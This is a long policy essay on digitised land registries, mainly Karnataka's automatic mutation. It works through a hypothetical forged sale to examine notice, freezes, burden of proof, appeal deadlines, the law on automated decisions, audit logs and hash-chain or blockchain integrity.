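Punjab's typists copied old registers, but Rwanda had almost no land records to copy. According to the World Bank's *Land Administration Reforms in Rwanda*, the registry held titles for only 20,000 parcels in 2005. By 2012 its database covered 10.4 million parcels.

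Locally trained surveyors walked each boundary with the owner and the neighbours and marked it on an aerial photograph. The neighbours signed a receipt for the claim. Officials displayed the names in public for at least two weeks before registering them, and listed disputed parcels separately. Disputes were common in places. *Pilot Land Tenure Registration in Rwanda* reports that pending conflicts held up more than 11% of urban certificates in the pilot. Rwanda's results therefore support asking people on the spot who owns what at least as much as they support putting the answers in a database.

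*Environmental and Gender Impacts of Land Tenure Regularization in Africa* (Ali, Deininger and Goldstein, 2011) evaluated the pilot by surveying 3,554 households on either side of the pilot areas' borders, about two and a half years after the work began. Rural households inside the borders were almost 10 percentage points more likely to build or maintain terraces and other protection against erosion. For households headed by women, the difference was about 19 points. This suggests that the households inside felt more secure, since few people would terrace a hillside they expected to lose. Yet when the researchers asked directly about the risk of expropriation, they found no significant difference.

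Legally married women were 17 percentage points more likely to count as joint owners after registration. Women living with a partner without a legal marriage were 8 points less likely to have documented ownership. Almost a quarter of couples had no marriage certificate. Because the register followed marriage law, a woman without a legal marriage could be worse off on paper even if she had farmed a plot with her partner for years.

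A small trial had exposed an error in the design while it was still easy to fix, and the government changed its procedure before the national roll-out. *Empowering Women through Land Tenure Regularization* evaluated the roll-out using 100 randomly selected sectors (local government areas). Women without marriage certificates were now more likely to be on the record than similar women in areas still waiting for the roll-out, though married women gained more. Both men and women felt safer from disputes and expropriation.

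Keeping the register current has been harder. In 2013–14 the registry recorded only 10,535 transactions, about one for every thousand parcels. After publicity campaigns and new local services, the number rose tenfold by 2015–16. Ali, Deininger and Duponchel (2016), in *Using administrative data to assess the impact and sustainability*, put registered sales in 2014–15 at 5.6% a year for residential land in Kigali, the capital, and 0.1% for farmland elsewhere. Farmland is sold less often, but they also found that many rural transfers stayed informal.

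Fees put some people off registering. The 2005 land law also barred owners from dividing farm parcels of a hectare or less, when the average household had only 0.72 hectares in total. A family that sold half of such a parcel could not lawfully register the sale. The government later placed land managers in nearly 400 sectors. *Improving sustainability of land administration through decentralized service provision* (Ali, Deininger and Duponchel, 2016) found that this raised registered sales but not registered inheritances.

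Chemonics' *Is Land Tenure Secure Enough in Rural Rwanda* (2016) is more optimistic, and argues that rural ownership was becoming more informal but was still secure enough for smallholders to invest. That is plausible while neighbours remember who bought which land. But after an informal sale the register still names the seller as the owner, so the buyer's children may later have to dispute ownership with the seller's children.

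On a 2014 index of bribery in land services, where 100 is the worst score, Rwanda scored 12 and Kenya 55. Bribery is also low in Rwanda's other public services, so registration can explain only part of its low score.

### Easier loans, mostly in towns

Andhra Pradesh computerised its 387 registration offices between 1999 and 2005, when the state still included what is now Telangana. *Going digital* (Deininger and Goyal, 2012) compares bank lending before and after each office switched. In a fully urban area, credit rose by 10.5% on average, and by about 15% from the third year on, according to *Benefits of Land Registry Digitization*, which Goyal wrote for the World Bank. Rural lending did not change, and neither did the number of registered sales in urban or rural areas.

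Goyal's explanation is that in towns the registry was the only written evidence of ownership, so banks gained from being able to search it for earlier mortgages. In villages, people relied on the revenue records. The state had computerised those too, but had not kept them current or linked them to the registry. An earlier version of the study by Deininger and Goyal found that a cut in stamp duty, the tax on registering a deed, had a much larger effect than computerisation.

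Computerisation made the entries easier to find but no more accurate. More lending is also an ambiguous sign of security, because the total includes any loans that fraudsters take out against other people's land.

*Developing the Mortgage Market* (D'Andrea, Hitayezu and colleagues, 2026) tracks 113,897 borrowers in Rwanda from 2008 to 2015, as mobile internet spread. Banks could check and register mortgages online. Where coverage improved, people moved from microfinance lenders to banks, which gave them larger loans at lower interest, and defaults did not rise. The share of people with any loan stayed the same, so the digital titles helped borrowers get better loans but did not help people whom every lender had turned away.

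### Bhoomi's critics

Fulari's *Digitizing Land Records* notes that Karnataka and Gujarat won praise for computerising their records. But in a 2007 paper on Karnataka's Bhoomi system, Solomon Benjamin and colleagues argued that digitisation around Bangalore had led to more bribery and slower transactions, and had helped very large buyers acquire land during the city's property boom. They wrote that control of the records had moved from the village to the taluk office, where developers had better connections than farmers. Farmers without such connections had to depend on brokers.

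Land prices in Bangalore were soaring, which would have attracted brokers and bribes even with paper records. The 2007 paper has no comparison area, so it cannot separate the effect of digitisation from that of rising prices. Its point about large buyers is still convincing, because a searchable register saves far more work for a developer who has to find the owners of hundreds of plots than for a family checking one. In Jharkhand, landlords' descendants have similarly used online records to find and sell plots that villagers were farming.

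Beg's results from Punjab don't contradict this. They describe ordinary farmland, where only about 1% of owners bought or sold land in a year, so speculators had little to exploit.

### A tahsildar's office in Sirsa

In Sirsa, a farming district in the northern Indian state of Haryana, 60 patwaris cover 333 villages. The tahsildar and twelve staff described how digital records work there in interviews and a group discussion. Patwaris submit entries through an app, but the entries have no legal force until the tahsildar authenticates them. Entries arrive faster than supervisors can check them, so authentication risks becoming a formality. When the connection fails, patwaris write on paper and type the entries in later, which adds copying errors.

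The software also rounds areas to decimals that do not fit the local units, kanals and marlas. The resulting differences hardly matter in a large field, but on the edge of Sirsa town even a small strip of land is worth a lot. Staff said the digital procedures could not settle several disputes over these differences. They also estimated that politicians' demands took up 20–30% of the tahsildar's working time, so computers had not freed the office from outside pressure.

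These are officials' accounts from a single office, with no count of wrong entries and no interviews with owners. But they do show a problem that Haryana's performance figures leave out, since an office can meet its deadline and close an appeal while the entry is still wrong. The Pioneer's *Haryana uploads over 40 crore revenue records* (2026) reports that the state completed nearly 95% of registrations within five days. Haryana also opens an appeal automatically when an office misses a deadline, and had closed 98.1% of more than 2.6 million such appeals across all departments.

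### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

Digitisation can benefit owners on average, as the economists find, and still be disastrous for some families, as the critics report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it saves each of a million owners 500 rupees in bribes and bus fares, but 1,000 families lose land worth 400,000 rupees each. The savings total 500 million rupees and the losses 400 million, so the average owner is 100 rupees better off.

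The survey that Beg used covered about 1,500 landowning households in Punjab per round. If one family in a thousand had lost its land, a round would include one or two such families, and the questions would probably not identify them. When a false mutation moves a field from one household to another, the share of households that own land stays the same, and the family that lost the field has no sale to report.

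Short studies can miss both problems and benefits. Beg's data end in 2015–16, soon after the last centres opened, and Lahore's officials were still working through more than 20,000 mutation problems in 2026. A woman whose brothers left her out of the record may not find out until one of them sells the land. Deininger and Ali, in *Land- and credit-market effects of urban land titling*, used 20 years of registry data from Lesotho and found that titling had no effect on mortgages at first but increased them in the longer term.

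On this evidence, digitisation has probably made owners with a correct entry safer, since fewer people can withhold their record or quietly rewrite it. It may have left owners with a wrong entry worse off, because more offices now act on the mistake. Nobody knows how many owners have a wrong entry. None of these studies tested auto-approved mutation, which Karnataka did not extend to sales until 2026.

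### What a random audit would check

A random audit could measure how many entries are wrong. An independent team would draw entries from the whole register and compare each one with the deed, inheritance papers or old register behind it. The team would then visit the land and find out who farms it, and since when, by asking the holder and the neighbours. Some mismatches would not be errors, for example where a tenant farms the land or the registered owner is a brother working in the city.

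If 1% of a sample of 2,000 entries turned out to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. Measuring rarer errors would require extra samples of the riskiest entries, such as recent inheritances and changes made without an official's decision.

A sample of current entries would miss people whose names have disappeared. So the team would also have to take names from the old registers, or from a list of the families in a village, and look for them in the new record. This would have found the farmers missing from the record in Chatterjeepuram.

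Revenue officials should not choose which places are audited. They helped select the villages for the Bihar and Karnataka surveys, and for a survey by NCAER (2025), an Indian economic research institute, in Punjab, Chandigarh, Delhi and Rajasthan. To find out whether a new system causes errors or only inherits them from older records, a state could move districts to the system in random order and audit all of them before and after the change, then again some years later.

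Haryana already requires something similar. Every five years, when the jamabandi is renewed, the tahsildar must check at least 25% of the holdings and of the mutations. If the state published how many of these checks found a mistake, owners would have a first measure of the error rate, though it would come from the office that approved the entries.

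## What does a person need in order to contest an entry?

A random audit can show a state how many of its entries are wrong, but it doesn't help an owner whose entry changed last week. Suppose a nurse named Kavitha works in Kuwait and owns two acres near Tumakuru, in Karnataka, which her cousin farms. On 1 June a man sells the plot at the sub-registrar's office, using a forged power of attorney that appears to let him sign for her. The deed gives the right survey number and area, so it passes the checks in Kaveri, the registration software. Nobody objects within seven days, and on the eighth night the software replaces Kavitha's name with the buyer's.

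Under presumptive title Kavitha still owns the land, but the buyer can now try to borrow against it.

### Who gets the notice

Kavitha did not know that she had seven days to object. Karnataka texts the parties to a mutation. It also alerts landholders to a change in their record if they gave a mobile number at registration, according to the *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records*. In a forged sale, the seller's number on the application may well be the forger's, so the registry has to send the notice to contact details it held before the sale. If it has none, or the message fails, an official should decide the case.

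DeshGujarat's *Land record changes to trigger SMS alerts for farmers in Gujarat* (2025) describes alerts about land record changes for farmers who link their mobile and Aadhaar (national identity) numbers to their records. If an alert arrives after the change is made, the owner has to appeal, whereas she could simply have objected beforehand.

Madhya Pradesh notifies more people. After a registration, the mutation case opens automatically and the users get its details by text, according to the Government of Madhya Pradesh's *Auto Trigger for Mutation Name Change in Madhya Pradesh* (2025). The Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj reports that the state also notifies other landholders in the village, so that a neighbour can warn an absent owner. If Karnataka did the same, each landholder would get about 19 alerts a year on average, since the state has roughly 700,000 notice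 cases a year across 37,175 villages. People might read that many, though landholders in villages near Bengaluru would get far more.

A neighbour who wants Kavitha's plot, however, has no reason to phone Kuwait with a warning. The alerts also tell the whole village which families are selling. The committee praises the practice but gives no figures on how many false transfers it has stopped.

Paper notice still matters. The State of Madhya Pradesh's *Section 110(3) in The M.P. Land Revenue Code, 1959* (1959) requires the tahsildar to notify everyone with an interest in the land, put up a notice at the office and publish it in the village. The *Karnataka Land Revenue Act, 1964* provides for an older way of reaching people on the spot. When officials seize land for unpaid revenue, they must announce it by "beat of drum or other customary mode" and fix a copy of the order to the land; a similar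 notice on Kavitha's field would have reached her cousin.

| Kind of notice | Whom it reaches | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text to the recorded holder | An owner abroad with a working number on file | Anyone whose number is missing, old or supplied by a forger |
| Alerts to other landholders | Neighbours who know the family | Owners with hostile neighbours |
| Paper notice in the village or at an office | People who pass by and can read it | An owner abroad |
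| Notice fixed to the land | Whoever farms or lives there | The owner of a plot that nobody visits |

Each kind of notice misses different people, so a registry needs more than one. It also needs proof that the notice went out, because a village officer can claim to have posted a notice without doing so. Karnataka's officers already photograph and map government plots, and they could photograph posted notices too.

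### The dead, children and co-owners

Text alerts don't help when the recorded holder has died, because the holder can't object if a forger sells the land in their name. Karnataka could use its village officers' reports of dead holders to flag these plots, as it flagged government land. It could then send every change to the plots' records to an official who would look for the heirs.

Children cannot object for themselves. *Section 109 in The M.P. Land Revenue Code, 1959* (State of Madhya Pradesh, 1959) has a guardian report land that a child acquires. This works when the child gains land, but if the guardian sells the child's land, a notice sent to the guardian reaches the person who may be cheating the child. Indian law generally requires a court's permission before a guardian sells a Hindu child's own property, but Karnataka's record of rights has no column for age, so the software cannot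 identify the sales that need it.

Joint holders can miss a notice that a relative receives. Karnataka's records name 2.1 owners on average. By the end of October 2024, the state had linked Aadhaar numbers for all the owners in about 49% of records, and for only some of them in another 13%. In a partly linked record, a brother might get an alert that his sister does not. Gujarat asks for the numbers of all co-owners for this reason. Automatic approval would be safer if a case went to an official whenever any co-owner's notice was unconfirmed.

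### Identity checks can stop a forger or an owner

In 2024 Kaveri accepted uploaded identity documents without comparing them with a central database, and checked income-tax numbers only for their format. The state was planning to add Aadhaar verification, which would stop someone pretending to be Kavitha. But the man with the power of attorney came under his own name. A fingerprint check would only have confirmed who he was, so the office needed to check with Kavitha.

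Owners in Andhra Pradesh can lock their land with a fingerprint or a one-time password so that nobody can transfer it without their consent, according to *Technology-led changes secure landowners' rights in Andhra Pradesh* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The state has also introduced a video identity check for powers of attorney from Indians living abroad. The article reads like a government statement and gives no figures for how many owners use the lock or how often it fails.

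Karnataka has proposed a weaker check. Under draft rules described in Deccan Herald's *Karnataka set to launch auto mutation system for property deals*, a sub-registrar could refuse a deed if the agent has no proof that the owner is alive. A notary, judge or Indian consul could certify that an owner abroad is alive. This would stop sales in the names of the dead, but Kavitha is alive, and the certificate would not show that she had agreed to sell.

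A lock can also shut out the rightful owner. Kavitha's Indian phone number may lapse while she is in Kuwait, and years of farm work can leave fingerprints too worn for a scanner to accept. An heir cannot unlock a plot that requires a dead parent's fingerprint. Worse, the lock protects whoever the record names as owner. If the buyer locks the plot on the ninth day, the lock works against Kavitha, so an official correcting an entry must be able to override the lock.

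An owner who declines Aadhaar linkage needs an equally good route on paper, with an official who checks other documents. The central government insists that linkage is voluntary, but she has little choice if declining means she gets no alerts and cannot sell.

### Seeing the papers behind the change

On 20 June the buyer comes to fence the field, and the cousin rings Kavitha. To explain what is wrong, she needs to see the deed, the power of attorney, the identity papers the man produced, and proof of where the office sent each notice.

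Bhoomi, the land records database, already gives her part of this. Anyone can use it to look up pending mutations in a village and past mutations of a plot. Kaveri once showed whole deeds to any user who logged in, but after cases of identity theft the state limited the free view to the first page or two and now charges a fee for the rest. The limit makes sense, because a deed contains signatures and personal details that a forger could copy. But the person whose name the software has just removed should get the whole file free once she proves who she is.

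The owner also needs to know why the entry was changed. An officer can explain why a deed looked genuine, but when software makes the change, the only available explanation is that the fields matched and nobody objected. The registry should print that explanation on the extract so that a lender knows no official examined the sale. A one-word answer, like the "rejected" that many applicants in Telangana received, gives an owner no reasoning to challenge.

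### A freeze while someone checks

If the buyer sells the plot again in July, a second person who may have paid in good faith will oppose the correction. Kavitha therefore needs a hold on further sales and mortgages from the day she states in writing that she never sold. The hold should let the cousin keep farming and leave the buyer's name on the record until someone has looked at the evidence. Punjab's committees in Pakistan got into trouble partly because they moved people off land before a court had decided who owned it.

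A court's freeze on sales works only if the registration office can see it. In 2024, a stay order from a Karnataka revenue court entered the record of rights automatically, but someone had to upload a civil court's order by hand to Kaveri, the state's registration system. Until then, a sub-registrar could register another sale without knowing about the order. The Standing Committee reports that 26 states and territories have their High Courts' approval to link court software with land and registration databases, and that pilots have begun in some states.

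Freezes are also easy to abuse. A relative could block an honest sale and demand money to withdraw the complaint. To limit this, the registry could offer an immediate freeze only to someone who was named in the record shortly before the change or who has documents to support a claim. The freeze could end after thirty days unless an official extends it and gives reasons. A person who lies to get a freeze should pay the other side's costs.

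### Who should have to prove the sale?

Kavitha's complaint then goes to a person, who has to examine the sale. Checking that the software waited seven days wouldn't help, because it did. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, in *Digitisation vs Discretion* (2026), argues that automated mutation leaves little room for scrutiny and that even minor errors often need a court. The reviewer also needs some legal training. Indian Masterminds' *Delayed Justice in Land Disputes* reports that a petitioner has requested legally qualified officials in land disputes, and that the Supreme Court has so far only asked the government to respond.

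Karnataka's law also presumes that entries are true. The usual justification is that an official had a duty to check them, but it is much weaker here because no official checked anything on the eighth night. The presumption would also make Kavitha prove that she did not sign a paper she has never seen.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the presumption. Most sales are genuine, and the sub-registrar did see the people who came to the office. If buyers had to prove a purchase again whenever a seller challenged it because they regretted the price, the record would be of little use to a bank.

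A narrower rule would answer most of this objection. Kavitha would show that she was the recorded holder on 31 May and swear that she authorised no sale. The buyer would then have to prove the sale, as Pakistan's courts already require, and if the evidence was evenly balanced, Kavitha would get her entry back. An honest buyer can usually prove a sale easily, because Karnataka photographs and thumbprints the people who come to register a deed. Once an official has examined the sale at a proper hearing, the ordinary presumption could apply again.

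*The Karnataka Land Revenue (Amendment) Bill, 2025* (Karnataka Legislative Assembly, 2025) proposed to narrow revenue officers' legal protection in mutation matters and to require them to prove they acted in good faith. That might make officers more careful, but it would not help Kavitha, because no officer decided her case.

### Can silence count as consent?

In an honest sale, the seller has already consented by signing the deed. The notice only gives other people a chance to object, and the registry can fairly go ahead if they don't. In Kavitha's case the signature is false, so the registry has only her silence to treat as consent. Her silence is not evidence of consent unless the notice reached her, she understood it and she had time to reply. The earlier formula used the chances of these same three things to work out how many errors survived.

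Software can therefore reasonably complete a routine sale when nobody objects, but a court should not later treat Kavitha's silence as evidence that she agreed. Inheritance needs a stricter rule, because often nobody has signed anything. If a brother applies as the only heir and his sister doesn't respond, she could lose her half share in the record. An official should approve such a change only after finding out who the heirs are and hearing from each of them.

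Karnataka's deemed permission to take land out of farming also relies on silence, but unlike Kavitha, the officials who stay silent have received the application and have a duty to answer it.

### How long the right to object should last

Seven days is very short for someone abroad. Thirty days would do little harm to an honest buyer, since the deed has already transferred ownership, though a loan or farm payment might arrive three weeks later.

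After the entry changes, Kavitha can appeal under section 136 of Karnataka's land revenue law, which gives an affected person sixty days from the communication of an order or from learning of a certified entry. *Srishail vs The State Of Karnataka And Ors* (Justice Yerur, 2026) quotes the section in full. This is much fairer to absent owners than Telangana's one-year limit, which runs from the entry itself. But the buyer may argue that Kavitha learned of the change earlier than she says, perhaps because the new entry was online. Proof of when a notice reached her would help settle this. The section was written when officers certified entries, so a buyer's lawyer might also question whether a server's signature counts as certification. CourtBeat News reports that people who miss the notice period can appeal, so the revenue department seems to think it does.

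Officials cannot always start the appeal for an owner. The Karnataka High Court (2025) held that an Assistant Commissioner could act under the appeal provision only if an aggrieved person had challenged the mutation. In that case, a tahsildar had raised a mismatch in the recorded areas. The Deputy Commissioner, one rank higher, can reopen a case without an application but must first hear anyone the new order would harm.

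The strongest objection to a generous time limit is that it makes every sale uncertain. Suppose the buyer sells to a family that builds a house, and Kavitha contests the entry fifteen years later. The family checked the record and did nothing wrong, and the witnesses to the first sale may be dead. If this could happen to any buyer, people would pay less for all land and banks would lend less against it.

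In India, the Allahabad High Court (2026) held that officials in Uttar Pradesh can remove fraudulent mutation entries at any time. But it also called a mutation application made after 45 years an abuse of process, according to Supreme Today's *Excessive Delay of 45 Years in Mutation Application Constitutes Abuse of Process* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the first applies to fraud and the second to people who knew of their claim and did nothing.

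A workable time limit would treat forgers and later buyers differently. It should never protect a forger or anyone who knew of the forgery. Against an innocent buyer, Kavitha might have sixty days from learning of the entry to contest it, with an outer limit of several years. For an owner who is a child, the outer limit would start only at adulthood. Twelve years would match the usual Indian limit for suing to recover possession from someone who holds land against the owner's right. After that, the family could keep the house, but Kavitha would have lost her land through no fault of her own, and it would be hard to justify giving her nothing.

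### An appeal that ends

An appeal helps an owner much less if nobody decides it. Srishail, the buyer in Justice Yerur's case, registered his purchase of about three acres in July 2022. The tahsildar ruled against entering his name in August 2023. In February 2026 the High Court sent him back to the appeal he had already filed and told the appeal officer to decide it within six weeks. In the Karnataka High Court's *Mallamma & Another Versus The Tahsildar, Tahsil Office, Chincholi & Others* (2026), the owners had asked officials in January 2022 to correct entries that named the state and a health centre as owners of their land, and the judgment came in March 2026.

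In Karnataka's revenue courts, 36% of the cases pending in late 2024 had waited between one and five years. More than a quarter of the backlog was in the Bengaluru Urban district. Construction World's *Bengaluru's Land Dispute Backlog Persists* counts 16,355 pending cases there, 8,937 of which had waited over three years, although the government had ordered decisions within three to six months. Appeals under section 136, the kind Kavitha would file, were especially slow. Officials blamed the work of sending notices and collecting documents.

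The Assistant Commissioners' courts in the district held 10,324 of these cases. They hold hearings on Tuesdays and Thursdays, so clearing the cases in six months would mean almost 200 decisions every hearing day, even with no new cases, which is too fast for anyone to examine a disputed signature properly.

Other states have tried orders and special sittings. In May 2026 a Bihar minister gave districts 15 days to decide mutation cases that had waited more than 120 days (Patna Press, *Bihar Government Orders Disposal Of Long-Pending Land Mutation Cases Within 15 Days*, 2026). Himachal Pradesh settled more than 460,000 revenue cases at special sittings in two years, but only 11,789 of them were corrections, according to government figures in The Tribune's *4.62 lakh revenue cases settled in two years in Lok Adalats*. Tamil Nadu sets no deadline for cases in its tenancy revenue courts (Government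 of Tamil Nadu, *Dashboard for Pending Cases*, 2026).

In August 2026 the Standing Committee recommended that states set time limits for mutation, correction and other revenue cases and monitor the backlog online. The recommendation is not binding. A busy officer may also be tempted to reject pending cases to meet a deadline. If the officer misses the deadline, it is better to move the case to a superior and keep the freeze in place, so that neither side wins by default.

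Kavitha can follow her case online from abroad, but in 2024 Karnataka's revenue courts heard cases only in person. She would have to fly home or give someone a power of attorney, the same kind of document that led to her losing the entry. A video hearing with an identity check at the Indian embassy would be safer and cheaper.

### Correcting every copy

Even if Kavitha wins and Bhoomi shows her name again, the buyer's loan may still be attached to the plot. Banks receive land data through Karnataka's farmer registry. In Madhya Pradesh, registration also sends the new name to city bodies and to electricity and water utilities, so a false buyer could soon have bills in his name that look like evidence of possession.

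The correction has to reach every office that received the false entry. The registry should keep a list of those offices, send them the correction and give Kavitha their confirmations. Otherwise she must visit each office herself, and a later update may copy the old entry back into Bhoomi. A lender that relied on the false entry also needs notice, because it may want to be heard before it loses its security.

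### What the law on automated decisions offers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers several of these steps. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies even if the software doesn't use AI, so it would cover fixed rules like Karnataka's. But a statute can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and a land registry would probably rely on that exception. The article explicitly grants rights to human review and to contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or consent.

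Other articles of the GDPR may be more useful to an owner. If she disputes data, she can ask the office to restrict use of the data while it checks them, which resembles a freeze. If the office makes a correction, it must notify everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if an official signs it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score produced by the German company SCHUFA is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. By the same reasoning, a registry that almost always follows a fraud score could fall under the article even if a clerk gives the final approval. The case did not involve a land registry, so this remains unsettled.

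Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 grants a similar right and also requires an office that makes a fully automated decision with legal or significant effects to tell the person in writing. The person can then ask for a new decision that is not solely automated. Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act of 2015 applies whether or not a computer is involved. Before taking an action likely to harm someone's rights, officials must give notice, reasons and a chance to be heard. If they fail to give reasons on request, the law presumes that they had no good reason unless someone proves otherwise. If this presumption were applied to a machine-made entry, the registry would bear the burden of explaining the entry.

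India has no equivalent of Article 22. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires personal data to be accurate if an office is likely to use them to make a decision about someone. But the Act's right to correction mainly covers data that people agreed to share, and a state keeps land records under its own laws, without needing the owner's consent. The Act also excludes personal data that someone is legally required to publish, which may include much of the public land record. Under the government's timetable of November 2025, most of the Act's duties do not start until May 2027.

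The EU's AI Act would add little for someone like Kavitha. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses leaves out land registration. The list includes AI that helps judicial authorities apply the law to facts. In Germany local courts keep the land register, so a tool that drafted their decisions might count as high-risk. The duties for these high-risk uses have not yet taken effect.

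## What should an audit trail record, and what can a blockchain prove?

When Kavitha appeals, the buyer may argue that the registry notified her of the sale and she ignored it. To check this, the appeal officer needs an audit trail, which is a log of who or what changed the entry, when, on what evidence and under which rule or software version. A list of only times and logins would not be enough.

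| Field | What the log should hold | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | Every name, share and area before and after the change | Basingh Munda's family in Jharkhand needed its own papers to show that half an acre had gone |
| Source document | The deed, will or court order, and where to find it | An owner can dispute a paper only after seeing it |
| Who or what acted | A person's login and location, or the name of the program | Detectives in Telangana are looking for misused logins |
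| Rule or model version | The exact version running at that moment | A faulty version may have changed many other entries |
| Model output and confidence | An AI model's draft, its score and any change a clerk made | A clerk who changed nothing may not have read the draft |
| Notices | The number or address, where the office got it, and proof of delivery | A forger can supply a false number |
| Objections | What the person wrote, when, and who decided on it | The office cannot later claim that nobody objected |
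| Reversal path | Who can undo the entry, by when, and which offices received it | A correction has to reach every copy |

The model's row would be blank in Karnataka, where the software follows fixed rules, but the Bangladeshi system that reads handwritten registers would need it. How carefully a clerk there checks a page depends on the model's confidence score, so a court looking into a misread plot number would want to see that score.

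### Kavitha's mutation in the log

A log of the forged sale might look like this. The times, logins and version numbers are invented.

| Time | Who or what acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 11:40 | Sub-registrar, login 417 | Registered deed 2210, which an agent signed under a power of attorney |
| 1 June, 11:52 | Kaveri, version 2.8 | Matched the seller's name, survey number and area; sent the sale to Bhoomi |
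| 1 June, 12:05 | Bhoomi, version 5.1 | Texted the seller's number, taken from the application; the network confirmed delivery |
| 2 June, 16:30 | Village officer, login 903 | Reported posting the paper notice; attached no photograph |
| 8 June, 23:30 | Bhoomi, version 5.1, rule 14 | Found no objection; changed the holder of 2 acres from Kavitha to the buyer |
| 9 June, 00:10 | Bhoomi, version 5.1 | Sent the new entry to the farmer registry |
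| 22 June, 10:15 | Appeal office, login 52 | Received Kavitha's complaint; froze sales and mortgages; noted 19 August as the last day to appeal |

The third row largely refutes the buyer's argument. The text message arrived at a number that the man with the power of attorney had supplied. The village officer may or may not have posted the paper notice. No one contacted Kavitha through the details the registry already held.

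The officer could also search the log for other sales that used the same phone number, and might find more owners who don't yet know they have lost their entries. But the log cannot show whether the power of attorney is genuine. To find out, the officer would have to question the notary who certified it and check Kavitha's passport to see whether she was in India that day.

### The Post Office and its known errors

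The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows what can happen when courts trust a computer without seeing its records. From 1999 the Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

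Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted handing it over when a group of sub-postmasters sued. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

A wrong land entry rarely leads to a prison sentence, but Kavitha would face a similar problem if a court presumed the entry true and she could not see how Bhoomi had made it. Before relying on the presumption, the registry should have to produce the log, a dated list of known faults in each software version, and the names of everyone who can change data without using the normal screens.

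### Hash chains

An insider who can rewrite an entry can often rewrite the log too. Registries can make such changes detectable with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing a single letter of the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each new code from the new entry and the previous code, so each code depends on every entry up to that point.

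A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose four entries record areas of 212, 147, 325 and 98 hundredths of an acre. The first code is 212. Each later code comes from multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the new area and keeping the last three digits. A dishonest clerk later changes the second area from 147 to 174.

| Entry | Original area | Original code | Area after tampering | Code after tampering |
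|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 212 | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| 2 | 147 | 719 | 174 | 746 |
| 3 | 325 | 614 | 325 | 451 |
| 4 | 98 | 132 | 98 | 079 |

When the clerk changed one area, the last code went from 132 to 079, so anyone who had written down 132 would know the log had changed. This example has only a thousand possible codes, so the clerk could easily adjust another entry to get back to 132. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has so many possible codes that their number is 78 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

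### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a chain means recalculating every code after it, which is slow in a large register. A Merkle tree makes this faster by combining codes in pairs. Under the same toy rule, the first two areas give 719 and the last two give 173. Combining these gives 462, the single code at the top, called the root.

Suppose a woman owns the third plot, and her extract shows an area of 325. To prove that her entry is in the log, the registry gives her two numbers, 98 and 719. She combines 325 with 98 to get 173, then 719 with 173 to get 462, and compares the result with the published root. In a real tree she would receive hashes, so she would not see her neighbour's area.

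Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 10 million entries needs 24 hashes, because 23 doublings cover only about 8.4 million. With SHA-256, the 24 hashes take up 768 bytes, which fit in a QR code printed on an extract.

### Who holds the root?

None of this works if only the registry holds the root. An insider could change Kavitha's entry, recalculate the codes and present the new root as the original. Konashevych and Poblet (2018), in *Is Blockchain Hashing an Effective Method for Electronic Governance?*, describe such an attack, where the registry replaces both a record and its hash, and conclude that hashing then adds nothing to security. They also note that a hash cannot stop anyone from changing or deleting a record. It can help expose a forgery only if someone still has the original.

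Kavitha should therefore keep an old extract with its proof, and a court, newspaper or university should receive the root every day. A Ukrainian project that began in 2017 used a similar arrangement, in which the anti-corruption group Transparency International ran a computer that could read the ledger but not write to it. The project also regularly copied a hash of the ledger to a public blockchain.

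A blockchain is a hash chain that several computers, called nodes, keep and extend together. NIC, the Indian government's computing agency, says that nodes in different places each hold the same ledger. This makes it harder to change a record secretly if the nodes belong to people who don't trust one another. But most government systems are private blockchains, and India's government press office, PIB, says the controlling entity determines how secure those are. If one department runs every node, its most senior administrators may be able to rewrite every copy of the ledger.

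A registry can get most of a blockchain's protection from an ordinary database if it digitally signs the log and publishes the root hash. Konashevych and Poblet also thought digital signatures were a more plausible choice for governments, because standards already existed for replacing a stolen key and proving which official had signed. Their paper is eight years old, and blockchain systems may have closed some of those gaps, but a registry that uses one still has to settle who runs the nodes.

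Even a perfect log shows only that nobody has secretly altered an entry since the registry logged it. The forged sale of Kavitha's land would pass every test above, and the log would show the correct date and the buyer's name. *Constraints and Benefits of the Blockchain Use for Real Estate and* (2020) raises the question of how a registry should load all its existing titles into the first block. If a registry had done this for the two Bihar villages that researchers surveyed, about half of the records would have been wrong from the first day.

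### Correcting a log that nobody can erase

An append-only log never removes old entries, so the office corrects a mistake by adding a new one. If Kavitha wins, the office adds an entry that cancels the buyer's and restores her name, with the number and date of the order. Her extract then shows her as the holder, while the history still shows the buyer as holder from 8 June. A bank that lent to him on 15 June, a week before the freeze, could use that history to show what the record contained when it made the loan.

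Permanence is a bigger problem for privacy. Land records can contain identity numbers, phone numbers and details of family disputes. *A Secure Land Record Management System using Blockchain Technology* (2023) found that almost all the earlier designs it reviewed stored unencrypted land records on the blockchain. Ahma and Al-Saleh (2021), in *Harnessing Blockchain to Facilitate Digital Transformation*, are enthusiastic about the technology but warn that it may conflict with privacy laws that let people correct or delete their data.

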